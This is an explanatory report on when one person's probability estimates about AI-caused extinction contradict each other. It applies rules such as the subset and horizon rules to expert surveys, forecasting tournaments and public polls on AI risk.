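# Contradictory probabilities within one person's answers about AI risk

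## What makes one person's probabilities contradict each other

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often ask people how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, how likely extinction from any cause is by the same date, and how likely extinction is if companies build AI systems that outperform people at most work. In surveys, they put such questions to AI researchers and the general public. In forecasting tournaments, they put them to specialists and to generalists with good track records. Nobody can yet check most of the answers against events, but anyone can check one person's answers against each other. Because the events in the questions overlap, the probabilities a person gives for them can contradict each other as plainly as two statements can.

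A respondent (a person who answers a survey, interview or forecasting question) might give 10% for extinction from AI by 2100 and, a few questions later, 5% for extinction from all causes by 2100. These answers contradict each other, though neither is odd on its own. Exactly one of three things will happen by 2100: AI causes human extinction, something else causes it, or humanity survives. The respondent's probabilities for the three must therefore add up to 100%, and none can be negative. The 5% for all causes has to cover both extinction by AI and extinction by something else. Since the respondent gave 10% to extinction by AI, that leaves minus 5% for extinction by something else.

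Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), lists the requirements that rule this out. No possibility may have a probability below zero, the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to 1, and the probability of a proposition must equal the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. The imagined respondent's answers can meet the last two requirements only if some possibility has a probability below zero. This holds whatever the respondent thinks about pandemics or asteroids, because other causes can't lower the total, so the answer for all causes must be at least the 10% given for AI.

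A set of probabilities is *coherent* if some single probability distribution could produce all of them, and *incoherent* if none could. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives essentially this definition for a list of events and the numbers attached to them. A respondent who answers four questions does not need to have in mind a complete distribution over all possible futures. The answers are coherent if somebody could fill in the missing probabilities without changing those four.

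A person's probabilities can contradict each other even if there is no true probability of extinction for them to match. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) summarises the view of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti that the probability a person gives an event measures their degree of belief in it, given what they know at the time. Philosophers have defended coherence as a standard for such beliefs. One argument is that an incoherent person would accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Another is that some coherent set of answers would score better for accuracy than theirs whatever happens.

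### Three rules

The simplest rule compares an event with a broader one. If every future in which A happens is also a future in which B happens, then

P(A) ≤ P(B).

An event cannot be more probable than a broader event that contains it, a requirement this report calls the *subset rule*. Someone who gives 10% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from all causes breaks the rule, but would satisfy it by giving 12% for all causes. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call it the extension rule and regard it as the most basic qualitative law of probability. They note that it also holds in several rival theories of uncertainty, including those that replace a single probability with an upper and a lower one, so a respondent cannot easily justify breaking it by rejecting the standard theory. The rule applies to questions on any subject. *Logically Consistent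 Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forecasts by language models, uses the example of an election, where a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the larger margin cannot be more likely.

Dates give a special case of the same thing. Anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2100. So for an outcome U and two dates, s earlier than t,

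P(U by s) ≤ P(U by t).

Under the *horizon rule*, the probability that something happens by a date cannot fall as the date moves later. A respondent who gives 8% for extinction from AI by 2050 and 6% by 2100 breaks this rule. The same answers would be coherent if the questions had asked about extinction *between* now and 2050 and *between* 2050 and 2100, and they would imply 14% for the whole period.

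The remaining rule uses *conditional probability*, the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. The probability of U given C, written P(U|C), is the share of C's probability that belongs to futures in which U also happens. Suppose C is "companies build AI that outperforms people at most work by 2070" and U is "AI causes human extinction by 2100". A respondent can think C quite unlikely and still give a high P(U|C), because P(U|C) assumes that C happens. P(U|C) also differs from the probability that C and U both happen. Someone who gives 50% to C, and 10% to U given C, is committed to a 5% probability that both happen.

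In symbols, P(U|C) = P(U and C) / P(C), provided that P(C) is not zero. Multiplying both sides by P(C) gives P(U and C) = P(C)P(U|C). Now every future that contains U either contains C or does not, so the probability of U is the sum of those two parts:

P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not C)P(U|not C).

The *law of total probability* implies that a respondent who gives 50% for C, 10% for U given C and 2% for U given not C should give 5% + 1% = 6% for U. A *direct estimate* of U is the respondent's answer to a single question about U, not a figure calculated from other answers. If the direct estimate is 15%, the four answers are incoherent.

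The law still limits the direct estimate when a questionnaire leaves out one of the other probabilities. If P(C) is missing, the direct estimate must lie between the two conditional probabilities, here 2% and 10%, because the right-hand side is a weighted average of them. A direct estimate of 15% would therefore contradict the other answers. If P(U|not C) is missing instead, the limits are much wider. The first part of the sum is 5%, and the missing part could add anything from 0 to 50 percentage points, so any direct estimate from 5% to 55% is consistent. An estimate of 15% would then be consistent, since a P(U|not C) of 20% produces it, but an estimate of 3% would still be a contradiction.

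Coherence has other consequences. For example, Yuan and colleagues also require probabilities to sum to 1 across an event and its opposite, and across any list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur.

### Error, uncertainty, disagreement and revision

A person's probabilities can be coherent and still badly wrong. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, give the example of someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% sure that it does. These numbers are coherent because they sum to 100%, but the South African government's adherence to a similar belief led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to its not being the cause is incoherent, because the numbers sum to 100.9%, but is far closer to the truth. The paper uses this contrast to argue that coherence is a poor general measure of rationality. One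 can accept the distinction between coherence and accuracy without going that far. Incoherence shows that at least one of a person's answers is wrong, but not which one. The respondent who gave 10% for AI and 5% for all causes could fix the contradiction by raising the figure for all causes, lowering the figure for AI, or moving both to 7%, and logic alone does not favour any of these.

Being uncertain does not make a person's probabilities incoherent. Hess and Levine remark that a belief that a coin is 50% likely to land heads is coherent, even though the person holding it is as unsure of the result as possible. Likewise, a respondent who feels lost about AI can coherently give 40% for extinction from AI and 50% for extinction from all causes. Feeling lost may still make a person's numbers rough. Suppose a respondent gave two incoherent figures but meant "perhaps 5 to 15%" for AI and "perhaps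 3 to 12%" for all causes. Some pairs within those ranges are coherent, such as 6% and 9%, and some philosophers hold that a rational person may have vague probabilities of this kind. The two figures given are still incoherent, but their roughness is a reason to hesitate before reading much into the gap.

Incoherence is a contradiction among one person's own probabilities, so two people can disagree without either being incoherent. Tversky and Kahneman say that people with different knowledge or beliefs must be free to assign different probabilities to the same event. Such differences were wide in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in a relevant field gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, while the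 median superforecaster (a generalist forecaster with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions) gave it 1%. Those medians don't show how many participants, if any, were incoherent.

Averaging people's probabilities settles the differences between them, but the averages can still contain a contradiction that came from one person's answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives the example of a judge called Chris, who assigns 0.6 to "p and q" and 0 to q alone. The averages of Chris's and the other judges' answers still break the subset rule by making "p and q" more probable than q.

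Answers given at different times may conflict only because the respondent changed their mind. Suppose that in March a respondent gives 10% for extinction from AI, and in September, after reading a good deal over the summer, gives 5% for extinction from all causes. If their September figure for AI would also have been lower, say 3%, they never held an impossible pair of probabilities. Philosophers therefore separate the norms for a person's probabilities at one time from the norms for how those probabilities should change with new evidence. A change of mind can be unreasonable, but the three rules above apply only to answers that the person holds at the same time.

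### How little coherence demands

A respondent who gives 0% for extinction from AI, from every other cause, and by every date is coherent. So is one who gives 99% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 99% for extinction from all causes by 2100. The second respondent's answers imply that other causes add nothing to the total and that the chance of survival to 2100 is 1%, which is a valid probability distribution. Most people would call at least one of these respondents unreasonable, but they would need evidence about AI, pandemics or war to show it.

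Someone who gives the same number every time can still contradict himself. If he answers 50% to extinction from AI, 50% to extinction from something else and 50% to extinction from any cause, the last answer should be 100%, because the first two exclude each other and their probabilities add up. Always answering 0% also fails if he is asked for the probability that humanity survives, because the probabilities of extinction and survival must sum to 100%.

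Some philosophers, whom Lin calls subjective Bayesians, think that coherence is the only logical requirement on a person's starting opinions. Lin contrasts them with objective Bayesians, who would add at least a requirement to avoid bias, which roughly means spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Both camps reject the contradictions discussed here. Since answers of 0% and 99% can both be coherent, contradicting oneself is an error that has nothing to do with being an optimist or a pessimist about AI.

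### What a test needs

Showing that a person's probabilities are incoherent requires answers from that person, given on the same occasion, to questions about logically related events. Many published results fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probabilities of events in the following year. Half of the students judged the probability of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood drowning more than 1,000. The geometric means were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood, even though the second event is a case of the first. This is good evidence that mentioning the earthquake raised the estimates. But no student judged both events, so the experiment did not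 show that any one student's probabilities contradicted each other. Tversky and Kahneman call this kind of violation a conjunction "error" when it appears only between groups, and a conjunction "fallacy" when one person commits it in a direct comparison.

A person's probabilities can differ from one occasion to the next even if they haven't changed their mind. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that people often give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Some reversals between two sessions will therefore come from this variation alone.

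The XPT's questions are one suitable set. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a forum analysis of its forecasts, lists questions on extinction in general and on extinction from AI, a pair to which the subset rule applies. The subset relation must also hold between the events as the respondent understood them. In one early study by Tversky and Kahneman, most respondents thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. That looks like a clear violation, but respondents may well have taken "teacher" to exclude those who teach sport, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that they could not tell which explanation was right.

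Few published studies count the people whose probabilities about AI risk contradict each other. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports such a count from an experiment on another subject. Respondents first estimated directly how likely a decision maker was to carry out some action. They then estimated what chance of success she would give the action, and the lowest chance at which she would go ahead. The researchers compared each person's direct estimate with what that person's later answers implied. About 70% of the judgments were consistent, but nearly 64% of the participants were inconsistent at least once. The more linked questions each person answers, the further apart the rate per judgment and the rate per person can be.

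## Results that look contradictory but may not be

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which it sends to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. In the 2022 survey, the median probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 5%. The median for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, since a government or a cult could also bring it about with an AI that obeys it perfectly. The probability for loss of control should therefore be no higher than the general one, so the AI researchers appear to have broken the subset rule.

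These two medians don't show that any respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 149 respondents answered the general version and 162 others answered the version about control.

### One survey, different people

ESPAI uses a *split sample*, in which the researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a question. This keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts see how much the wording affects the answers. In 2023, about half of the respondents got the general version, about a quarter got the control version, and the rest got a new version that limited the general question to the next 100 years.

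| Cause of extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 answers | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 answers | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 15.7% | 5% | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 20.5% | 10% | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | – | – | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

A contradiction between groups is weaker evidence than it looks that any one person's answers conflict. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz began his account of the 2023 results, in *AI Impacts Survey*, under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions", which is a natural reaction to a table like this one.

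Because respondents were assigned to the versions at random, a gap between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance. The spread of answers that Grace and colleagues report allows a rough estimate of how much chance could explain. In 2022 the means for the control version and the general version were 4.8 percentage points apart, and the standard error of that difference (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce) was about 2.7 points. Chance could just about explain that gap. In 2023, with far more respondents, the gap was 3.2 points and the standard error only 1.2. That gap is hard to explain by chance, so the wording probably did raise the estimates, much as mentioning an earthquake raised the estimates of a flood in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

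If so, some people who answered the general version would have given a higher number to the control version. As with the flood estimates, that doesn't make any one person incoherent, and someone who saw both questions might have noticed the problem and adjusted. Some respondents may also have read the control version as "how likely is extinction *if* humans can't control AI?" That is a conditional probability, which can easily be higher than the probability of extinction from AI in general.

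The medians also make the gap look larger than it is. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave a probability of at least 10%. The 51.4% must belong to the control version, since no other version had a median of 10%. That median reached 10% because slightly more than half of the respondents gave at least that much. Because people like round numbers, a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, give a better idea of how far apart the groups were.

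AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and the median for the general version had risen to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. The 1,489 answers pooled across all three versions had a mean of 18.2%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the same survey, gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. Neither article gives separate medians for the control version and the 100-year version, so we can't tell from them whether the reversal persisted. We can't infer it from the similar general and pooled means either, because a high figure for the control version and a low one for the 100-year version would cancel out in the pooled mean.

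Logic that applies to one person's answers can fail when each answer comes from a different group. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods notes that the median was 5% for the next 100 years, and infers that researchers presumably put the risk for all time at 5% or more. This applies the horizon rule across groups, assuming that the people who got the 100-year version would have given at least as high a number for all time. The same step from the control version would imply a median of at least 10% for the general version in 2023, but the actual median was 5%. AI Impacts concludes only that the median is at least 5%, which the general version supports directly.

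Comparisons between groups are even harder to interpret without random assignment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard, using a question adapted from ESPAI's general version. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers in 2023. The paper attributes the difference to several things: the audience chose to attend, the question had an extra qualification, respondents picked a range instead of writing a number, and more than two years had passed. Two groups that differ in these ways can give very different probabilities without anyone contradicting themselves.

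### Which rules survive in a group's figures

If the same people answer both questions and each of them is coherent, their medians must obey the subset rule. For example, let *m* be the group's median probability of extinction from all causes. At least half of the group gave *m* or less for all causes. Each of those people gave AI no more than they gave all causes, so at least half of the group also gave AI *m* or less, and the median for AI can't be higher than *m*. The means must obey the rule too, because if nobody's figure for AI is above their figure for all causes, the average can't be either. The same is true of the horizon rule, which is a case of the subset rule.

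If the medians of a single group break the subset rule, at least one person in the group gave incoherent answers, but it may be only one. Suppose three people give 1%, 7% and 9% for extinction from AI and, in the same order, 2%, 5% and 10% for extinction from all causes. The medians are 7% for AI and 5% for all causes, although only the second person's answers break the rule.

The median answers can be consistent even when some individuals' answers are not. Suppose three people give 10%, 2% and 3% for AI, and 5%, 6% and 8%, respectively, for all causes. The medians are 3% and 6%, which are consistent, but the first person has given AI a higher probability than all causes combined.

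Adding up is different. A coherent person's figures for AI and for other causes sum to their figure for all causes, but medians need not, even if everyone in the group is coherent:

| | AI | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| Person B | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Person C | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Mean | 3⅔% | 3⅔% | 7⅓% |

The medians for AI and for other causes are 5% each, which add up to 10%, but the median for the total is 6%. This can happen even if everyone adds correctly, because no one person holds all three median views. A is below the median for AI, B is below the median for other causes, and C is above the median for the total. The means do add up, because adding each person's figures and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then adding.

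Someone who tried to work out a missing figure by subtracting the median for AI from the median for the total would get 1% for the risk from other causes, when two of the three people put it at 5%.

Means can also break a rule that involves multiplication, even when each person's answers follow it. Let C be the event that companies build AI that outperforms people at most work, and suppose two people both give extinction from AI a probability of zero if C doesn't happen. One of them gives C a probability of 90% and extinction given C a probability of 20%. By the law of total probability, this person should give extinction from AI 18%. The other gives C 10% and extinction given C 2%, and so should give extinction 0.2%. If both people give these answers, their mean probability of extinction is 9.1%. But their mean for C is 50% and their mean for extinction given C is 11%, and multiplying these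 gives only 5.5%.

Both people are coherent. The gap arises because the one who thinks C is likely also thinks it is dangerous, and multiplying the two averages ignores that connection. An analyst can account for it by multiplying each person's probabilities before averaging. The two people's probabilities that C and extinction both happen are 18% and 0.2%, which average to the correct 9.1%. Dividing this by the mean probability of C gives 18.2%, the conditional probability consistent with the other two means. This is well above the 11% obtained by averaging the conditional probabilities directly.

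Forecasting websites make this sort of multiplication tempting. Metaculus, which combines volunteers' forecasts, has a series of questions on the chance of a global catastrophe, the chance that AI is the cause if one happens, and the chance that a catastrophe caused by AI kills at least 95% of humanity. Multiplying the three combined forecasts gives a rough probability that AI wipes out all or nearly all of humanity. The site has also had a separate question on human extinction by 2100, and its forecast can look inconsistent with that product.

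Such a mismatch is a reason to be careful with the site's numbers, but it isn't evidence that any forecaster is incoherent. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer and when to update, so the forecasts come from different sets of people. Even if the same people had answered every question on the same day, multiplying the group's figures could go wrong in the way just described. And killing 95% of humanity is not extinction, so the product could be higher than the extinction forecast without any contradiction.

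### The same words, different events

Two answers from one person can also look contradictory because the person was thinking of different events than the reader is. Readers usually can't tell whether this happened, because surveys collect numbers without reasons. A small survey from 2021 is a useful exception.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger 2021). Both were about the chance that the future turns out to be worth "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research, and 30% for it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

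Of the 19 respondents whose comments Bensinger quotes beside their numbers, five gave the higher figure to too little safety research. This looks contradictory because safety research is largely meant to make AI systems do what people intend. If too little of it ruins the future, it presumably does so through systems that do something else. The subset rule would then apply, and the research figure should not be the higher one. Bensinger expected some people to give the lower figure to research, because they might think that AI could go wrong even after a huge research effort.

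Three of the five explained this convincingly. One gave 10% for too little research and 5% for AI systems that don't do what people intended. Bensinger had told respondents to imagine a massive research effort as the alternative, and this person thought it might also prevent coordination failures between people, including nuclear war. Too little research could then lead to a future ruined by nuclear war even if every AI system did what its owners wanted. Another, who gave 73% and 70%, thought that some dangers of AI have technical solutions but don't involve AI systems defying anyone's intentions. The third gave 98% and 96%. The difference reflected the remote possibility that people deliberately save a small part of the future's value, far less than better research would have secured. AI systems would then do what people intended, but the future would still be drastically worse than it could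 have been.

Each of these explanations describes a future in which the event about research occurs but the event about intentions does not, which is enough for the answers to be coherent.

The other two explanations, as Bensinger quotes them, don't show how the respondents' numbers fit together. A respondent who gave 68% and 63% counted cases in which some people do enough safety research but others ignore it or apply it badly. That is a reason to give a high figure for research, but AI systems built by people who ignored the research would presumably fail to do what those people intended, so these cases seem to fall under both questions. The last respondent gave 80% and 70%, and said that a lot depends on whether "wanted/intended" refers to people's present values or to the values they would have after reflection. That may well be true, but it doesn't show which reading makes the two numbers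 consistent.

Respondents wrote these comments in an optional field on the survey form, and someone who notices that a pair of their numbers looks strange can often find a reading that makes sense of it. So even when a comment gives a coherent reading, the respondent may not have had it in mind when choosing the numbers.

Other comments show how much an answer can depend on how the respondent reads the question. One person gave 10% for research and 50% for intentions, but thought that on a narrower reading the 50% would be "more like 15%". Another gave 48% and 56%, but would have lowered the 56% to 38% on a literal reading. That would have reversed the order of the two answers without any change in what this person expected to happen. A third, who gave 20% to both questions, was unsure whether "drastically less than it could have been" covered a future that is excellent but could have been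 far better, and tried to "split the difference" between the two readings. The resulting 20% is not really the probability of the event under either reading, and it's unclear what to test it against.

The person who answered Bensinger's questions with 68% and 63% gave probabilities that sum to 131%. This is consistent because the outcomes in the two questions can both happen. One bad future can result both from too little research and from AI systems that don't do what people intended.

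Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had a similar problem with *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), in which researchers judged how likely various kinds of AI catastrophe were. Some respondents were unsure what counted. If someone counts a war fought with AI weapons both as war and as misuse of AI, their figures for the separate scenarios may add up to more than 100% of the catastrophes they expect. Whether this is a contradiction depends on whether the survey defined the scenarios as mutually exclusive and whether the respondent understood them that way.

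### The pair that ESPAI respondents did answer

ESPAI contains two related questions that the same people answered. In 2023, everyone who completed the survey got one version of the extinction question and a question about the long-run impact of *high-level machine intelligence*, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second question, respondents had to assume that such machines will exist at some point and divide 100% among possible impacts on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The example of an extremely bad impact was human extinction. AI Impacts reports that 97% and 95% of respondents answered the two types of question.

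Extinction is surely an extremely bad outcome, so one would expect extremely bad outcomes to get the higher probability. But they got a mean of 9% from 2,704 people, while the three versions of the extinction question had means of 14.4%, 16.2% and 19.4%. Since nearly the same people answered both questions, some of them must have given a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment than to extremely bad outcomes. Even if each of these people answered 100% for extinction or disempowerment and 0% for extremely bad outcomes, the published numbers show that it would take more than 100 of them to produce the difference between the means, after allowing for respondents who skipped a question. The real number is probably much larger, because few people are likely to have given such extreme answers.

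It would be wrong to call all these people incoherent, though, since the events are not strictly nested. One reason is the assumption about high-level machine intelligence, which respondents had to make for one question and not for the other. Consider someone who gives high-level machine intelligence an 80% chance of ever existing. If it does exist, they give extremely bad outcomes 5%, and every one of those outcomes is extinction. If it never exists, they give extinction from AI 30%, because they think that weaker AI might well kill everyone before anybody builds anything better. Their probability of extinction from AI is then

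0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

This person can answer 10% to the extinction question and 5% to the question about extremely bad outcomes without any contradiction.

I would not expect many researchers to think this way, however.

The example works only if AI is more dangerous when high-level machine intelligence never arrives than when it does. Anyone who thinks the opposite should give a higher probability of extremely bad outcomes when asked to assume that it will arrive.

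A more ordinary explanation is that some respondents may not consider all severe disempowerment extremely bad. The extinction question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. A respondent might imagine people living long, comfortable lives under AI systems they can never overrule, and count this as severe disempowerment without rating the overall impact on humanity as extremely bad. Their probability for extinction or disempowerment could then be higher than their probability for an extremely bad outcome.

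Other differences in how respondents read the questions would have the opposite effect. "Extremely bad" could include a worldwide dictatorship or mass suffering without human extinction or loss of control to machines, and anyone who counted such outcomes should have given "extremely bad" a higher probability. AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to explain aloud how they interpret them, but its *FAQ* still lists this uncertainty among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, so it is unclear how much of either probability was for literal extinction.

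No one seems to have published a count of the people who gave the higher figure to extinction or disempowerment, let alone of those whose two answers were incoherent as they understood the questions. Grace and colleagues checked individuals' answers about dates for probabilities that fell over time, but they compared the two extinction-related questions only by medians, means and the share of respondents who gave at least 10%.

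## A higher risk from AI than from all causes combined

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at 1 in 10. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and disasters that people survive without any hope of recovery. His two figures satisfy the subset rule, since 1 in 10 is less than 1 in 6. The difference, about 1 in 15, is the chance of a catastrophe from other causes, including engineered pandemics (1 in 30) and nuclear war (1 in 1,000).

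If Ord had given 1 in 10 for the total risk as well as for AI, his answers would still be coherent, but they would imply that in the 90% of futures without a catastrophe from AI, there is no chance of one from a pandemic, a war or anything else. He could then keep his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics only if AI also caused every one of those pandemics.

Equal answers often come from rounding. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% and thinks everything else adds 0.05% has a total of 10.05%, and will probably write 10%. It would be unfair to conclude that this person sees no risk from other causes, such as asteroids.

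This kind of inference is less reliable with group figures. In a forum discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a reader noticed that Metaculus's forecast for a global catastrophe, about 14%, roughly equalled the sum of its forecasts for the separate causes, and asked whether the site's forecasters thought a catastrophe from an unknown source was unlikely. Another user pointed out that different people forecast on each Metaculus question.

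### The tournament that asked both questions

The XPT is a good place to look for individuals who break the rule, because most of its participants forecast the risk of extinction both from AI and from all causes. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Over four stages, they forecast first alone and later in teams, which discussed the questions and wrote summaries of the arguments on each side. They could revise their forecasts until the end of October 2022.

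Tournament organisers cannot wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed also measuring how well forecasters predict each other's judgments. The XPT used this idea for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions were closest got the highest scores. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations. These incentives reward effort, but the score for predicting others does not depend on whether a person's own forecasts are consistent with each other, so a participant could predict everyone else perfectly while giving a 10% risk from AI and a 5% risk from all causes combined.

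The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive. Its AI question asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by a given date. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, describes the total as covering extinction "from any source". The word "cause" could be read to include or exclude futures in which AI only contributed to extinction. On either reading, the total includes every future that the AI question counts, because humanity falls below the threshold in all of them.

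For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.38% from AI and 1% from all causes. The domain experts' medians were 3% and 6%. In both pairs, the risk from AI is lower than the risk from all causes, as the subset rule requires. But the experts' 3% is the median of the AI experts alone, while their 6% is the median of experts from all the tournament's fields.

These figures are easy to mix up. Later in the same interview, Karger recalled the AI figures as 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the totals for all causes. A listener who compared his figures with the published totals would conclude that both groups thought other causes added no risk.

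The superforecasters' medians do come from much the same people. Consistent medians can still hide contradictions, though, even among a large majority of a group. This imaginary group of five has exactly the superforecasters' medians:

| | Extinction from AI | Extinction from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Person B | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Person C | 0.38% | 1% |
| Person D | 10% | 5% |
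| Person E | 10% | 5% |
| Median | 0.38% | 1% |

Everyone except C has broken the subset rule. The same arrangement works for larger groups, so in a group of 89 people with these medians, as many as 88 could have contradicted themselves. Nothing suggests that the real superforecasters answered like this.

### Individual forecasts in the XPT

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found 157 individual forecasts of extinction from all causes by 2100 and 163 of extinction from AI. So at most 157 people can have answered both questions. If all the forecasts came from the tournament's 169 participants, at least 151 people answered both.

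Grilo reports the forecasts as annual risks. Converted to the whole period from 2023 to 2100, they look like this:

| | AI | All causes |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| Median | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 95th percentile | 37% | 49% |
| Highest forecast | 92% | 96% |

Except for the highest forecasts, the table's figures exclude people who answered exactly zero. If the same people had answered both questions and all of them were coherent, no figure in the AI column could be higher than the one beside it, and none is. But the table would look the same if someone had shuffled the AI forecasts among the participants, so that the person with 92% for AI had 1% for all causes.

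Nobody seems to have published a count of XPT participants whose figure for AI exceeded their figure for all causes combined. Grilo studied the spread of the forecasts but gives no such count. A central question in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the journal version of the tournament results, is why four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. That may be right, but it would not by itself explain an AI figure above the total, because a person can look for confirming evidence and still give coherent numbers.

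The Forecasting Research Institute has released the individual forecasts, so an analyst could match each person's answers for AI and for all causes and count how often the one for AI was higher. Some of these reversals would mean little, because a participant might have raised the AI figure after a team discussion and forgotten to update the total. The tournament had 172 questions, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, so someone probably forgot an update. The analyst should compare forecasts from the same stage where possible and report the size of each reversal, since 8% for AI and 7.9% in total is a much smaller contradiction than 8% and 1%.

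Five participants gave exactly 0% for extinction from all causes, and seven gave exactly 0% for extinction from AI. Grilo calls such forecasts unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and he excludes them from his averages and percentiles. He supposes that these people meant "astronomically low". A test of coherence should include them, because a total of 0% is coherent only if the same person also gives AI 0%. The published numbers don't show whether all five did. Perhaps they did, and the other two AI zeros came from people with a positive total. Or one of the five may have given AI one in a billion, which would break the rule only negligibly.

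It is unclear whether the tournament's software checked one answer against another, though it evidently accepted zeros. One participant later recalled other forecasters giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. If that is accurate, the software allowed at least one kind of contradiction. If it warned forecasters about others, any count of contradictions would be harder to interpret, because some people would have fixed their numbers without rethinking them.

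### Members of the public

The institute also asked members of the public about extinction. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 2% for AI and 5% for all causes. Here too, no count seems to have been published of people who gave AI a higher probability than all causes combined.

Such a count would depend heavily on how the survey asked for probabilities. When the institute asked for odds ("1 in ...") and gave examples of very unlikely events, the public's median for all causes was about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages, which surprised an institute employee who commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A survey that asked about AI in percentages and about all causes in odds could therefore produce many violations. Each would be a real contradiction between two stated probabilities, but it would be due more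 to the answer format than to the respondent's view of AI.

Some polls use words in place of numbers. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause the end of the human race, but only 34% thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would go extinct within 100 years. If everyone answered both questions, at least 10% of respondents must have called the first likely and not the second. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because the question about AI had no time limit. A person who expects AI to end the human race in 300 years can coherently give both. The gap was wider for nuclear war, at 70% against 34%, so it is not specific to AI.

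### Could such a pair of answers make sense?

The respondent whose probabilities of extinction by 2100 are 10% from AI and 5% from all causes might explain that causes overlap, which is certainly true. The XPT teams discussed AI systems that release a deadly pathogen, and militaries that let AI influence the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A forecaster could count these disasters under AI, under pandemics or nuclear war, or under both.

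For two causes A and B, the probability that at least one of them brings about extinction is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose a respondent puts the risk from AI at 6% and the risk from pathogens at 5%, and both figures include a 3% risk that an AI uses a pathogen. The total risk from the two causes is then 6% + 5% − 3% = 8%, although the separate figures add up to 11%. But overlap can't make the risk from a single cause higher than the total. Even if an AI were behind every deadly pathogen, the total would still be at least 6%.

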